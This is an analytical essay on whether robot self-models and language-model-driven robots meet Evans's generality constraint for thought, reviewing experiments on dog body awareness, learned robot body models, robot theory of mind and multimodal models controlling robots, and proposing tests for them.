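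In the first trial of the test condition, 27 of the remaining 32 dogs left the mat, compared with 14 of 32 in the control. Across all trials, dogs in the test condition also left sooner and were more likely to have the toy in their mouths when they left. They left the mat in 113 test trials, and in 77 of these they then gave the toy to the owner, or tried to, with the mat still attached to it.

Lenkei and her colleagues conclude that the dogs understood that their bodies were the obstacle. Dogs have failed the mirror test, so this would mean an animal can recognise its body as an obstacle without recognising its reflection. An earlier study found that elephants also pass the obstacle task, but it had no control with an object fixed to the ground, because the researchers could not find one that elephants were unable to move.

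A simpler explanation is still possible. The toy in the control condition could move only about 5 cm, so a dog that kept hold of it could not easily back off the mat. The researchers therefore timed when the dogs' hind feet left the mat, since the dogs could move these freely in either condition. The hind feet left sooner in the test condition over all the trials, but there was no significant difference in the first trials, which are the ones that rule out learning during the experiment. So the first-trial results do not rule out an effect of the short tether, and the hind-foot difference over all the trials could reflect learning.

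The tugged mat is also an imperfect control, because it differed from the test in more than who caused the movement. The dog was sitting idle when the mat was tugged, but in the test it was pulling at a toy when the mat moved.

In Khvatov's framework, minimal self-related awareness does not require a concept of "I", but he still asks for more evidence before crediting an animal with it. He says researchers should vary a property of the animal's own body or action, check that the animal's behaviour depends on how that property relates to the obstacle, and see whether the animal copes with new arrangements. The dog experiment varied what held the toy down, but not the dog's weight or how much of its body was on the mat.

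If the researchers' interpretation is correct, the dogs used information about their bodies for more than controlling their limbs. They treated the body as a heavy thing standing on another thing, which partly resembles Evans's idea of oneself as an object among others. But they still used this information to act, and the experiment did not test recombination. A better test would put a heavy box on the mat in place of the dog. If a dog that had learned to step off the mat then pushed the box off without further training, it would have applied the same idea of an obstacle to something other than itself.

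### How much recombination is enough

Evans's constraint exempts combinations that apply a property to the wrong category of object, such as "Caesar is a prime number". In 2004 Elisabeth Camp argued against this exemption, pointing out that people can draw inferences from such sentences. If Caesar is a prime number, he is not divisible by six. People also use these inferences to understand metaphors. When a runner says that her knee is a liar, her friends understand that she can't rely on what she feels in it, although a knee is the wrong kind of thing to lie. Camp saw no good reason to deny that sentences with such inferential roles can be true or false, so she concluded that the constraint should not exempt category mistakes.

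Others have defended weaker versions of Evans's generality constraint. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's version and offers a new argument for a weaker one, on which a thinker must be able to recombine her thoughts over some reasonable range of objects and properties. Peter Carruthers has defended a version weak enough for insects to meet. On his account, a creature that can think that a is F must be able to combine each of these concepts with some of its others, but need not be able to combine it with all of them. A bee might be able to represent nectar as north of the hive and pollen as east of it, and to swap the two directions, while being unable to combine either direction with most of the other things it represents.

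The versions make very different demands on someone who thinks that her foot is cold:

| Version | What else she must be able to think |
|---|---|
| Camp | Any combination of her concepts, including that her foot is a prime number |
| Evans | Any combination that respects categories, including that a stranger's foot is cold |
| *The generality of particular thought* | Combinations over a reasonable range of objects and properties |
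| Carruthers | Some other thoughts about her foot, and that some other things are cold |

The confinement argument is strongest on Evans's or Camp's version of the generality constraint. Bodily awareness fails both versions because it cannot present a stranger's foot as cold. Being limited to one body matters much less on Carruthers's version, because "cold" can already apply to both a hand and a foot.

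Feeling a variety of things is different from being able to recombine thoughts. The passenger feels a cold hand only when something cools her hand or disturbs the nerves from it. She cannot produce that experience by combining her awareness of her hand with her awareness of cold, but she can think that her hand is cold whenever she likes, even when it is warm. The philosopher Richard Heck argued that perception and thought have different kinds of content, since only conceptual states meet the generality constraint. Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, rejects Heck's argument. But even if perception and thought share a kind of content, the constraint concerns what a thinker can do with that content. A weak version of the constraint requires fewer combinations, but the thinker must still be able to make them herself.

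## Whether a robot self-model could meet the generality constraint

A woman who feels that her elbow is bent can also think that a stranger's elbow is bent, or that her own elbow needs an X-ray. One way to see how far a robot self-model is from having this ability is to list some of the combinations a thinker could make and check which of them the model can represent.

### Twelve combinations

Three subjects (this robot, another robot and a table) and four properties (having a bent elbow, occupying a certain point p in the room, weighing 5 kg, and having been repaired yesterday) can be combined into 12 thoughts. A person who understood all the subjects and properties could think each of these thoughts, except perhaps that the table has a bent elbow.

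| | Has a bent elbow | Occupies point p | Weighs 5 kg | Was repaired yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This robot | Self-model | Self-model | No | No |
| Another robot | With body parameters | With body parameters | No | No |
| Table | Possible category mistake | With a shared map | No | No |

The 2022 Columbia arm's self-model takes joint angles and a point and computes whether the body occupies that point. It covers two cells, and even that count is generous, because the joint sensors supply the elbow's angle and the model doesn't need to compute it.

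If the model also takes body parameters, such as link lengths, it can cover the same two properties for another robot. Suppose p is at (0.30, 0.18) m, and a flat two-link arm has its shoulder at 0° and its elbow at 90°. If its links are 0.30 and 0.20 m long, the forearm passes through p. A second arm in the same place and posture, with both links 0.25 m long and 4 cm thick, misses p by 3 cm.

A map of obstacles in the same coordinates adds one more cell, the proposition that the table occupies p. Chen and colleagues kept this kind of information outside the self-model. The network computed only a point's distance from the arm. The planning program stored where a block was and passed points on its surface through the network to check for collisions.

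That makes five cells out of 12. It may be unfair to include "The table's elbow is bent", since tables have no elbows. Evans would exclude it as a category mistake, which would make the score five out of 11. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, agrees with Camp that there is no good reason to exclude such thoughts.

The grid is only an illustration, and the score depends on the choice of rows and columns. A separate column for each joint would raise the score, and columns for colour, price and owner would lower it. The empty cells are more informative than the total. A repair yesterday makes no difference to where the arm is now, so representing the repair would not help a model that learns only from postures and positions.

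### Why a new posture is not a new thought

The 2022 network can predict the arm's shape in postures that the arm never adopted during training. Interpolation explains this ability, even though it looks a little like thinking a new thought. Suppose a program has recorded the position of the two-link arm's hand with the elbow at 80° and at 100°, and must estimate its position at 90°. The average of the two recorded positions is (0.300, 0.197), only 3 mm from the true position of (0.300, 0.200). A neural network interpolates in a more complicated way, but it also relies on similar postures putting the arm in similar places. Interpolating between arm postures cannot produce a thought about a table or a repair.

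A defender of the self-model could answer that it does recombine things. If it can represent that posture A fills point p and posture B fills point r, it can also represent that A fills r and B fills p. This has the form of Evans's constraint, with postures as the subjects and points as part of the properties. But a multiplication table passes the same test, since anyone who can look up 3 × 4 and 5 × 6 can also look up 3 × 6 and 5 × 4. The self-model takes a posture and a point as inputs and represents only one relation between them, that the posture fills the point. The woman with the bent elbow, by contrast, can combine her idea of an elbow with many unrelated properties, and her idea of being bent with many unrelated things.

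The number of answers the self-model can give doesn't affect whether it meets the generality constraint. Grzankowski distinguishes the generality of thought from its productivity, the thesis that people can in principle think infinitely many thoughts. The self-model accepts any point in space and any set of joint angles, so it has something like productivity without generality.

A better test is to add a new property, which Evans's thinker could at once apply to everything she can already think about. Chen and colleagues had to do this because some tasks required the arm to touch a ball with its gripper, and their network computed only the distance to the nearest part of the body. They attached two more layers to the part of the network that processes joint angles and trained these layers to predict the gripper's position. This worked better than training a separate network from scratch,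 so what the first network had learned about postures was useful for a second purpose. That is a modest step towards the reusable abilities Evans described, but the new property needed its own training data and applied only to this arm.

### Recombining the parts of a body

An explicit model has parts that a program can rearrange. If a description of the two-link arm contains an upper arm of 0.30 m and a forearm of 0.20 m, a program can swap the two lengths and compute where the new arm's hand would be. With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the hand would be at (0.20, 0.30). The program needs no new training, because the same equations apply to any pair of lengths.

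Chen and Tan use one formula for both their arms and their four-legged robot, changing only the list of which joint is attached to which. The formula also worked when they tested every joint of the simulated arm at angles between 4° and 61° beyond the range of the training data. This is extrapolation, but it still concerns where the parts of a body are.

*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method for obtaining an explicit description of a damaged robot's body from inertial measurements. The robot records these measurements while walking with its normal gait, since random movements could damage it further. The method identifies the damage and produces equations for how the damaged robot moves. The researchers tested it on data from slopes, sand and rocky ground.

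The case for recombination is strongest when the program makes the combinations itself, as the 2006 robot's search program did. It varied the simulated bodies and kept those that fit the recorded data. It could represent a front leg as short and a back leg as long, and then the reverse. If the weakest versions of the generality constraint required only such swaps, this program would satisfy them.

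Its range was still very narrow, because it could combine limbs only with sizes and connections. Length is promising, though, because it applies to tables and doorways as well as to limbs. Chen and Tan's controller applied width to both the robot's gripper and the object, although only to decide on a grasp. It chose how far to open the gripper from the object's size, and this opening suited the object in all 108 conditions they tested, whereas a fixed opening suited none.

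### One model for many bodies

A model that covers many bodies might represent more than "this arm, here". In *Reconfigurable Robot Identification from Motion Data*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify a robot's body from data about its movement. The robot has a 20-sided trunk and four legs with three joints each. An engineer can attach the legs to different faces and mount each link at any of 12 angles. The researchers considered only symmetrical bodies with 30 possible leg arrangements, which left six mounting angles to identify and about 90 million possible bodies. They trained the network to infer the leg arrangement and the six angles using simulations of 200,000 of these bodies moving at random.

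On 40,000 simulated robots it had not trained on, the network identified the leg arrangement 96 percent of the time and each mounting angle about 75 percent of the time. Guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time for the leg arrangement and 8 percent for each angle. If the errors were independent, the network would get all six angles right in about 18 percent of cases. On two real robots, it got both leg arrangements right, but only three of the six angles on one robot and four on the other.

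Hu and colleagues describe the input as proprioceptive, which is somewhat generous because it included the trunk's position in space. An ordinary inertial sensor measures that position poorly, and the real robots' data came from a tracking camera. Without the trunk's position, accuracy on the mounting angles fell to about 59 percent.

This is closer to recombination than predicting a new posture is. A robot in the test set may have a leg arrangement and angles that all occurred in training, but never in that combination. But the network combines these properties only with each other. It doesn't represent the robot that has them, because the robot is always whichever one is sending data. Similarly, a thermometer carried from the kitchen to the bedroom measures the temperature of each room but can't represent that the kitchen is warmer. The network can identify one body after another, but it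 can't represent that one robot's leg is mounted differently from another's.

Two models from 2026 make predictions from a description of the body. For *RoboMorpher*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 descriptions of robot arms, generated many new arms with similar proportions, and calculated where each link would be at various joint angles. They trained a network on 40 million pairs of a body and a posture to compress each posture into a short code and reconstruct the joint angles and link positions from it. A larger system uses these codes to control arms that were not in this training set.

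On ten tabletop tasks with generated arms, the system succeeded in 23.27 percent of trials. A version that was not trained to predict the links' positions succeeded in 5.33 percent, and a system that predicted joint angles directly, without codes, succeeded in about 8 percent. No version could stack objects reliably.

Two features of this network limit what it adds to the grid. First, the same code can stand for different joint angles on different robots, because the network decodes it using the body description. "Bent to 90°" means the same for both arms only after decoding. Second, the network computes the joint angles and link positions as separate outputs, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces the two to agree exactly. It could therefore output a straight elbow together with a hand position that only a bent elbow would allow, whereas a person who thinks her elbow is straight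 can infer that her hand is not on her shoulder.

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) provides better evidence that a learned model can handle new combinations. Its network predicts how a four-legged robot will move from a description that includes leg lengths, the distances between the hips, total mass and motor strength. The researchers trained the network on seven robots and tested it on an eighth. They did this three times, leaving a different robot out of the training each time.

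The most difficult of the three, the Unitree B2, was larger, heavier and stronger than most of the others, and no robot in training had the same combination of features. In simulated trials of up to 1,000 steps, it kept going for an average of 925 steps, compared with 961 under a controller trained specifically on the B2 and 337 under a controller that received the same description but had no model of how the robot would move. The researchers suggest that the physics of walking changes smoothly as a leg gets longer or a body gets heavier, but the best way to walk may change abruptly.

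They attribute success on the two more typical robots to interpolation between the bodies in training, and they describe the B2 as a case of interpolation on some features and mild extrapolation on others. So a new combination of properties doesn't always require recombination in Evans's sense. If every property is a number on a fixed list, a new combination is a new point in the same space, and a network may handle it the same way it handles a new posture.

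Mass is one of the inputs, so a model of this kind could add "weighs 5 kg" for this robot and another robot. Together with the other extensions, that would bring the total to seven cells. But the description only covers the features of a four-legged robot with three segments in each leg, so it can't represent a table, or even a robot with an extra joint.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, separates work on explicit self-models from work that handles differences between bodies inside the controller. Explicit self-models are more promising as a source of thoughts, because if a controller has merely adjusted to a longer arm, no other program can look up the arm's length and reason with it.

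### Predicting another robot

The ability to think of another robot as one thinks of oneself is also part of what psychologists call theory of mind. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) defines this as the capacity to explain, predict and justify others' behaviour by ascribing mental states such as goals and beliefs to them. It identifies a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati as the first systematic attempt to bring the idea into robotics.

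Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, tested whether a machine could predict another robot's behaviour from images alone. A small robot moved around an enclosure towards green circles that stood for food. It followed one of four programs: going straight to the food, making one turn on the way, zigzagging, or going straight only if no obstacle blocked its view. An overhead camera recorded the scene. The observer, a neural network, received a 64-by-64-pixel image and produced another image in which a dark smear marked the robot's predicted path.

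The observer's predictions succeeded in 98.5 percent of cases. For three of the behaviours, it had already received the first half of the movement. The fourth was harder, because the observer had only the opening scene, and the robot stayed still if an obstacle blocked its view of the food. The food was visible to the overhead camera either way, so the observer had to learn that the outcome depended on whether the food was in the robot's line of sight.

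The researchers deliberately gave the observer no symbols and did not ask whether it could identify the robot's goal. They were looking for a visual ability that might have come before theory of mind in evolution. Avoiding symbols suits that aim, but it is a drawback for the generality constraint because the prediction is a picture of one robot's path, and no part of the picture stands for the robot or for its goal.

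The observer also had no body of its own to move. If an engineer installed both this network and the 2022 self-model in one robot, that robot could predict that the other robot will occupy p and compute that it occupies p itself. But the network would output a dark patch in an image, while the self-model would output a distance below zero. Without a further program that treated these as the same property, the robot would resemble Evans's creature with separate responses. It would fill two cells in the same column without having a single idea of occupying a point that it could apply to both robots.

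A different design would use the robot's own self-model for both its own body and the other robot's. Chen and his colleagues mention earlier work on understanding other agents by building self-models, and the psychological theory that people predict others by imagining themselves in their place. If the other robot had the same shape, a program could estimate its joint angles from a camera image, feed them into the self-model, and compute the space that robot fills. The same relation between joint angles and occupied space would then apply to both bodies. The program would also need to record whose posture it was working on, and none of the self-models contains such a record.

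A follow-up paper, *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), applied visual prediction to hide-and-seek. The system predicted up to 25 seconds ahead, 175 percent beyond the period covered in training. This result does not show whether the system could apply to itself what it predicts about its opponent.

### Thinkers and their components

The generality constraint may be the wrong test for a self-model, because Evans's constraint applies to thinkers and a self-model is a component. The human body schema would do no better at meeting it, so if every component had to meet the constraint, no human would count as a thinker. The patient JA could point to his arm without being able to say where it was, but nobody concludes that he could not think about arms.

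Evans made the same point about hearing, in a footnote that Grzankowski quotes. The brain works out where a sound comes from partly by using the delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other. In a simplified form,

delay = d sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears, c is the speed of sound and θ is the angle of the source from straight ahead. If the ears are 0.20 m apart and sound travels at 340 m/s, a sound from directly to one side reaches the farther ear about 0.6 milliseconds late. Evans held that a brain that performs such a computation represents the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. There is no reason to expect it to represent the speed of light, or the distance between anything else. A self-model that uses the length of a forearm is likewise under no obligation to represent the length of a table leg.

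This objection is correct, so a self-model's low score on the grid does not show that the robot cannot think. But the constraint must then apply to the robot as a whole. Apart from its self-model, the 2022 arm had little more than programs for planning, control and detecting damage. The planner's record of obstacles adds the cell about the table, but no other part of the arm could use the fact that the elbow is bent to infer anything else, so the arm as a whole still does not meet the constraint.

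Clapp warns in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that philosophers have invoked the constraint for different purposes, and that problems arise when they do not specify which interpretation they mean. Evans introduced it as a condition on theories of thought. Using it to decide whether a particular machine has thoughts is a different purpose, and requires some allowance for accidents. As Grzankowski notes, a blow to the head might prevent someone from forming a thought that she should be able to form under the constraint. The same allowance applies to a robot with a flat battery, but not to a network that has no input for tables, because that network fails the constraint even when it is working properly.

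The objection also distinguishes a self-model that becomes conceptual, so that its own contents can combine with ideas about tables, repairs and other robots, from a self-model that a conceptual thinker uses. An accountant can use a calculator to think about money without the calculator having to think about money. Similarly, a robot's reasoning system might use the self-model to check whether the elbow is bent and draw conclusions from the result, while the self-model continues to turn joint angles into distances.

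Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, describes human concepts in a way that fits this second claim. Someone's concept of Paris lets her retrieve the stored belief that Paris is the capital of France, but Shea argues that concepts often provide information by running simulations instead. A robot's concept of its own body might work this way. If somebody asked the robot whether it would fit inside a cupboard, its reasoning system would run the self-model on several folded postures, find one that fits, and treat "I would fit in the cupboard" as a fact. It could then infer that a smaller robot would fit too.

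Whether information must change when it passes from the self-model to such a reasoning system depends on one's view of content. Evans thought perception and thought have different kinds of content, so on his view the system would have to convert a nonconceptual state into a conceptual one. Grzankowski argues that the two can have the same content, and that generality comes from the abilities a thinker brings to it. On that view, the fact that the elbow is bent could pass unchanged from the self-model to a belief, and the reasoning system would supply everything that made the belief a thought.

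The philosopher Quilty-Dunn rejects the assumption that concepts depend on abilities and treats concepts as a kind of representation. On this view, some perceptual representations of objects are already conceptual before a creature can use them in inference. A self-model could then contain concepts even if the robot could use them only to move, but its representations would still need the right structure. The 2022 network outputs a distance, and no part of that output stands for the arm or for being bent. Chen and Tan's list of links and axes is a better candidate because it has a separate entry for each part of the body, although a list of parts and positions is not yet a set of propositions about them.

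### What would count as success

To show the kind of generality Evans had in mind, a robot would have to use a fact about its own body as a premise in reasoning about something other than movement. It would also have to apply the same property to itself and to other things.

Suppose a shelf can bear 12 kg and already holds 8 kg. A warehouse clerk asks a small robot whether it could be stored there overnight. The robot has worked out from the load on its leg motors that it weighs 5 kg. It adds this to the 8 kg and answers that the shelf would be overloaded. It gives the same answer for another robot that weighs 5 kg, and says that a 3 kg table could go there. The robot can reach this conclusion about storage without moving or planning to move.

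A spreadsheet with three rows and four columns could give the same answers, so the experimenter needs controls. One is to remove the robot's 1.5 kg gripper without telling the robot. The robot and the load on the shelf now weigh 11.5 kg together, so the robot's answer about itself should change, while its answers about the other robot and the table should stay the same. If that first answer doesn't change, the robot was relying on a specification sheet rather than on its own body.

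Another control is to teach the robot a new property with a single example. An engineer could tell it that the other robot was repaired yesterday and so must not carry loads until someone inspects it. If the engineer then replaces a motor in the first robot's elbow, that robot should conclude, without further training, that it must not carry loads until it is inspected either. The engineer should also teach the robot a property of itself and test whether it can apply that property to the table, because a robot that passed in only one direction might have two separate rules.

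Detecting damage is the closest existing self-models come to a use outside movement. Chen and colleagues point out that identifying the type of damage is extremely helpful when the hardware needs repair. But an engineer, not the robot, uses that information to decide what to order and estimate how long the repair will take.

A robot that passed these tests still might not be able to think of itself as "I". Evans tied such thoughts both to a special disposition to act and to the thinker's idea of an objective world that she moves through, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A map that contained both the robot and the table would provide a small part of that idea. The robot would also have to treat the entry for "this robot" differently from the others when it acted. For example, if it concluded that "this robot" was too heavy for the shelf, it would stay off the shelf.

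The generality constraint is a necessary condition for thought, and Evans did not claim that it is sufficient. A robot that passed every test would have the organisation the constraint requires, but philosophers could still disagree about whether it understood what a repair is. The tests do not depend on how well the robot talks. A language model connected to a robot could give the clerk a fluent answer about the shelf from general knowledge of robots, so the most important result is whether the answer changes after someone removes the gripper.

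## Robots that describe their own bodies through a language model

A language model can easily produce sentences that a self-model cannot, such as a statement that a robot or a table weighs 5 kg or needs repair. Researchers have begun to connect language models to robots, both to describe the robot and to plan for it.

Most of these systems use a multimodal or vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. A program turns the robot's sensor readings into text, adds a camera image and a question or task, and sends everything to the model. The model outputs an answer or a plan, and other software controls the robot's movements. The model's general knowledge comes from text and pictures that people made, including many about robots. Its information about the particular robot is usually limited to what the latest message contains.

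Unlike a language model, a self-model learned by motor babbling stores information from one robot's own movements, but it can represent little besides that robot's body.

### A wheeled robot that had to say what it was

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to the Mecabot Pro, a low four-wheeled robot, to test whether the model could infer what kind of body it was in from sensor data alone. The robot explored for three and a half minutes under the control of a separate mapping program, while Gemini only observed.

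Each message gave the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, and a camera image. The researchers avoided technical words that might reveal the answer, for example by replacing "sensors" with "sources of information". Gemini had to estimate its size, its way of moving, what kind of entity it was, and its surroundings. The prompt illustrated the format with an absurd example, a "blue flying whale", and did not allow the answer "unknown". Every message also included a summary of Gemini's earlier answers.

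Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 5 against written criteria.

| Subject | Average score | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of entity | 3.27 | "Static sensing unit" at first, later a mobile indoor robot |
| Way of moving | 3.37 | Slight changes of position to avoid obstacles, in one late answer |
| Size (length × height × width) | 3.14 | 24 × 34 × 34 cm on average; the robot measures 54 × 23 × 58 cm |
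| Surroundings | 2.59 | Coherent but general descriptions of the scene |

A score of 5 for the kind of entity required Gemini to name the Mecabot Pro, which it never did.

Gemini's size estimates were poor. It described a robot taller than it was long, whereas the real one is less than half as tall as it is long, and the estimated volume was about 40 percent of the true volume. The average score was still above 3 because the criteria rewarded dimensions that were plausible for a mobile robot, whether or not they were accurate. Someone who knew only that the Mecabot was a small indoor robot could probably have scored as well.

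Gemini's answer for the kind of entity may also have been a guess. The researchers describe this field as the type of individual, "for example, a robot, a car or a human being". If the prompt used the same words, it included the right answer. Even without them, numerical speeds and distances in eight directions suggest a machine. A judge that is the same model as the one it scores is also likely to rate the same guesses as plausible.

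The researchers removed inputs one at a time to see which mattered. Without the camera, Gemini's score for identifying what kind of entity it was fell to 1.66, and it routinely described itself as an inspection drone "holding a fixed position". Without the summary of earlier answers, scores jumped between 0 and 5, especially for movement. Removing the wheel data, the distance readings or the accelerometer made little difference.

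Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the last result by saying that each of these sensors can partly make up for another. But the scores would look the same if Gemini had largely ignored all three. Removing all three at once would help to distinguish these explanations. The drone error suggests that when Gemini had less evidence about its body, it defaulted to describing another familiar kind of machine.

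The researchers also fitted a statistical model of how the scores influenced one another. The results suggested that identifying the kind of entity helped Gemini interpret its movement, but not the reverse. The researchers contrast this with infants, who learn what they are by moving, and attribute the difference to Gemini's "vast pre-trained knowledge of the world". That explanation is reasonable, but the statistics are weaker than they look because each of the 657 answers analysed fed into the next, so they were not independent. The total of 657 also conflicts with the stated rate of one reading per second, which would give 210.

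The study shows that a language model can use sensor data to classify the machine it is connected to, but gives little reason to think the model learned much about that machine's body. A useful control would be to mount the same sensors on a shopping trolley and have a person push it around. If Gemini still classified the trolley as an autonomous robot, its answer would be based on the sensors rather than the body.

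### Controlling a body from images alone

Newer models also have trouble keeping track of a body. In *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine vision-language models steered a simulated humanoid through furnished houses. Every half second, the model chose a simple action, such as walking a given distance or turning by a given angle. Separate software generated the movement and kept the humanoid from falling over, so failures came mostly from the model's choice of action.

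The task was to find an object, walk up to it and, in about half of the 1,218 episodes, sit on it. The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the object in 64.9 percent of episodes and reached it in 42.4 percent, but sat on it in only 16.8 percent of the episodes that required it. Its humanoid was colliding with something in 39.5 percent of steps. Siyao and colleagues conclude that current models recognise objects well but cannot reliably determine where their body is, or whether it has reached its target or hit something.

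The models received only the view from the humanoid's own camera and a text record of earlier steps, with no joint readings or contact signals. The results therefore show how little these models infer about a body from images, but they don't measure how well the models could use a body model if they had one.

### Six levels of "self model"

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self Model for Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, give the robot more information about itself. Their "self model" is much broader than a model of the body, because it also includes memory, prediction and decision-making. They propose six levels:

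| Level | Name | What the robot has |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Non-self model | Preset responses, with no representation of itself |
| L1 | Basic self-awareness | A fixed description of its body, short-term memory and a role that people assign |
| L2 | Basic self-adaptation | Predictions that it adjusts after feedback, and long-term memory |
| L3 | Socialized self | Knowledge of other agents and of social roles |
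| L4 | Sustained self-evolution | Its own goals and a memory of its own history |
| L5 | Full self-awareness | A worldview, ethical values and an identity that changes with experience |

They built L0 and L1 versions of a wheeled robot with one arm. For L2, they built only the memory. The higher levels are only descriptions so far.

The L1 body model is simple. It represents the space around the gripper as two half-spheres with a radius of 1.5 cm, which the designers chose in advance. A program checks how many points in the camera's depth data lie close to them and calculates a collision risk R. It then lowers the estimated chance G that a grasp will succeed:

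F = G · exp(−β Rᵞ / (1 − R + ε))

Here β and γ set how strongly risk counts, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If β and γ are both 1, a grasp with G = 0.80 drops to 0.62 at a risk of 0.2 and to 0.29 at a risk of 0.5. A language model breaks the instruction into steps, assesses whether they are feasible, and helps identify why a grasp failed.

With the collision estimate and a check on joint torques, the robot's grasping success rose from 72.7 to 81.8 percent of trials, and collisions fell from 27.3 to 9.1 percent. Navigation success rose from 33.4 percent without a map to 63.6 percent with a map of the current episode and 93.2 percent with maps from earlier episodes. The L1 robot completed a full task, finding a piece of rubbish and putting it in a bin, in 12.9 percent of trials, compared with 0.8 percent for the L0 robot.

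These gains are real, but few come from a better model of the body. A map of a house helps a robot find a cup whether or not the map represents the robot. In the tests of prediction, a general-purpose grasping program alone raised success from 23.5 to 76.5 percent, and adding error diagnosis raised it to 82.3 percent. The robot's "self-identity" was the role of room cleaner, which gave it access to stored advice about rubbish. Jiang and colleagues say their system beat earlier work at every stage, but three navigation-only methods in their comparison found the target more often.

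The diagnosis of failed grasps comes closest to a statement about the robot. It was right 83.3 percent of the time, but the program chose from a fixed set of failure types. The project's website, *Self Model*, lists question answering among the framework's uses, but the paper tests only navigation and manipulation.

### A functional sense of body ownership

The philosopher Shuqin Ma, in *Embodiment without Body* (2025), argues that an AI system could have a sense of body ownership without having a biological body. Ma starts from the rubber hand illusion and similar experiments with virtual bodies, which suggest that what people feel as their body is flexible. Ma therefore defines a body by its function, as the boundary through which an agent interacts with its surroundings. People's sense of owning a body depends on combining sight, touch and proprioception. An AI system could combine its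 own inputs in a similar way, using language to link them, if it had models of both the world and itself.

Ma distinguishes functional from phenomenal ownership of a body. A system has functional ownership if it can tell its body from its surroundings, use it to achieve goals, adapt to changes or damage, and attribute sensations to the right source. Phenomenal ownership is the feeling that a body is one's own, and whether a machine could have it depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Ma mainly discusses functional ownership and presents no experiment.

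The functional claim is plausible, partly because functional ownership requires so little. The 2022 Columbia arm already met many of the requirements without language, so a robot can have much of functional ownership without coming close to satisfying the generality constraint. Language could provide the missing generality, but only if it is connected to the body model. Ma proposes that connection but doesn't show how to build it.

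### A language model that queries a body model

*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does connect a vision-language model to a separate, partial model of a robot arm. The language model can query this body model to find out which way to move the gripper to shift the camera's view in a certain direction, where the tip of a held tool is, or whether the whole arm can follow a proposed path. The body model returns a numerical answer or "unknown", whereas Gemini was not allowed to answer "unknown".

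Suppose the arm is holding a pen upright, with the pen's tip 12 cm below the point on the gripper that the controller moves. To touch the tip to the paper, the controller must stop that point 12 cm above the paper. The language model determines where to write, and the body model supplies the 12 cm offset.

The system started with a recording of the arm putting bread in a basket, the manufacturer's description of the arm, and separate measurements. The language model completed 12 of 16 trials with the new system and 4 of 16 with a standard one, on tasks that involved placing a toy duck in a box, pushing an apple, writing a digit and pouring water. The samples are small, and the body model may not account for all of the improvement, because the new system also had other additions, such as separate checks on whether a step had worked.

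Lou and colleagues also let a correction to the body model affect what the system has learned about other objects. Suppose the system has recorded that an apple did not move when a fingertip stopped 3 cm away. If new measurements show that the finger is 2 cm longer than in the model, the gap was actually 1 cm. The system keeps the observation, recalculates the gap, and suspends any rule that depended on the old figure until the rule passes a new test.

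These conclusions go beyond what the babbled self-models could do, but they all still serve manipulation. Neither this evaluation nor those of the Gemini robot, the simulated humanoid and the L1 robot included a damaged arm, so they leave open whether an injury would change what a robot reports and infers about itself.

### Whether the combination satisfies the constraint

A language model can write a sentence for every cell of the earlier grid of subjects and properties, and for extra columns for colour, price and owner. Because the generality constraint applies to the whole robot, adding a language model might seem enough to satisfy it.

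However, the sentences may have nothing to do with the robot's body. If the manual gives the forearm as 20 cm, a language model can repeat that figure and draw sensible conclusions from it. But the controller may have learned from recent movements that the forearm is now 12 cm long. The robot would then reach correctly while giving the wrong length for its forearm. It could combine its sentences in new ways, but the information that guides its arm would be as isolated as before.

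This may demand too much. People think about their livers and their dates of birth without a body schema for either, and they are often wrong about their own height. A robot that relied on its manual could likewise have thoughts about itself, though mistaken ones. Evans's constraint does not require thoughts to be true. But this would not answer the question about the self-model, because the thoughts would come from the language model and the manual, and an engineer could delete the self-model without affecting them.

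For the self-model to contribute to thought, the language model has to use the same information that guides the robot's movement, and use it for more than movement, such as comparing the robot with other things. Lou and colleagues' system meets much of the first requirement, since its language model relies on the body model to choose movements. They did not test the second. Combining a language model with a self-model could therefore satisfy the constraint in a way that involves the self-model, but no result so far shows that it does.

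### Altering a limb without telling the language model

A direct test, like the earlier one with the missing gripper, is to change the robot's body and see whether its description of itself changes too. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) sets a similar requirement for language models he trained to answer questions about their own computations, such as which of many subnetworks ranked highest for a particular word. To count as a form of proprioception, a model's report must describe a real, checkable internal state that can't be read directly from the text. The report must also change when that state changes, even if the text stays the same.

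For a robot, this means asking the same questions in the same words before and after the alteration. For example, the flat arm has an upper arm of 30 cm and a forearm of 20 cm. Its self-model learns from movement, and the language model can query it. The language model also has the arm's original specification and the specification of another robot, whose arm can reach 45 cm. An engineer removes the last 8 cm of the forearm without recording the change, and the arm babbles until its self-model is accurate again. The language model gets no camera image of the arm, because it could use one to notice the change as it would in any other object.

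| Question | Before | After, using the self-model | After, using the old specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is your forearm? | 20 cm | 12 cm | 20 cm |
| Can you reach a cup 48 cm from your shoulder? | Yes | No, it is 6 cm too far | Yes |
| Which robot can reach farther? | This one, by 5 cm | The other one, by 3 cm | This one, by 5 cm |
| Would your forearm fit in a 15 cm box if someone took it off? | No | Yes | No |
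| How far can the other robot reach? | 45 cm | 45 cm | 45 cm |

The questions require a report, a plan and a comparison. The question about the box matters because its answer is not useful for moving the arm. The last question tests whether the robot has simply changed its answers about every arm.

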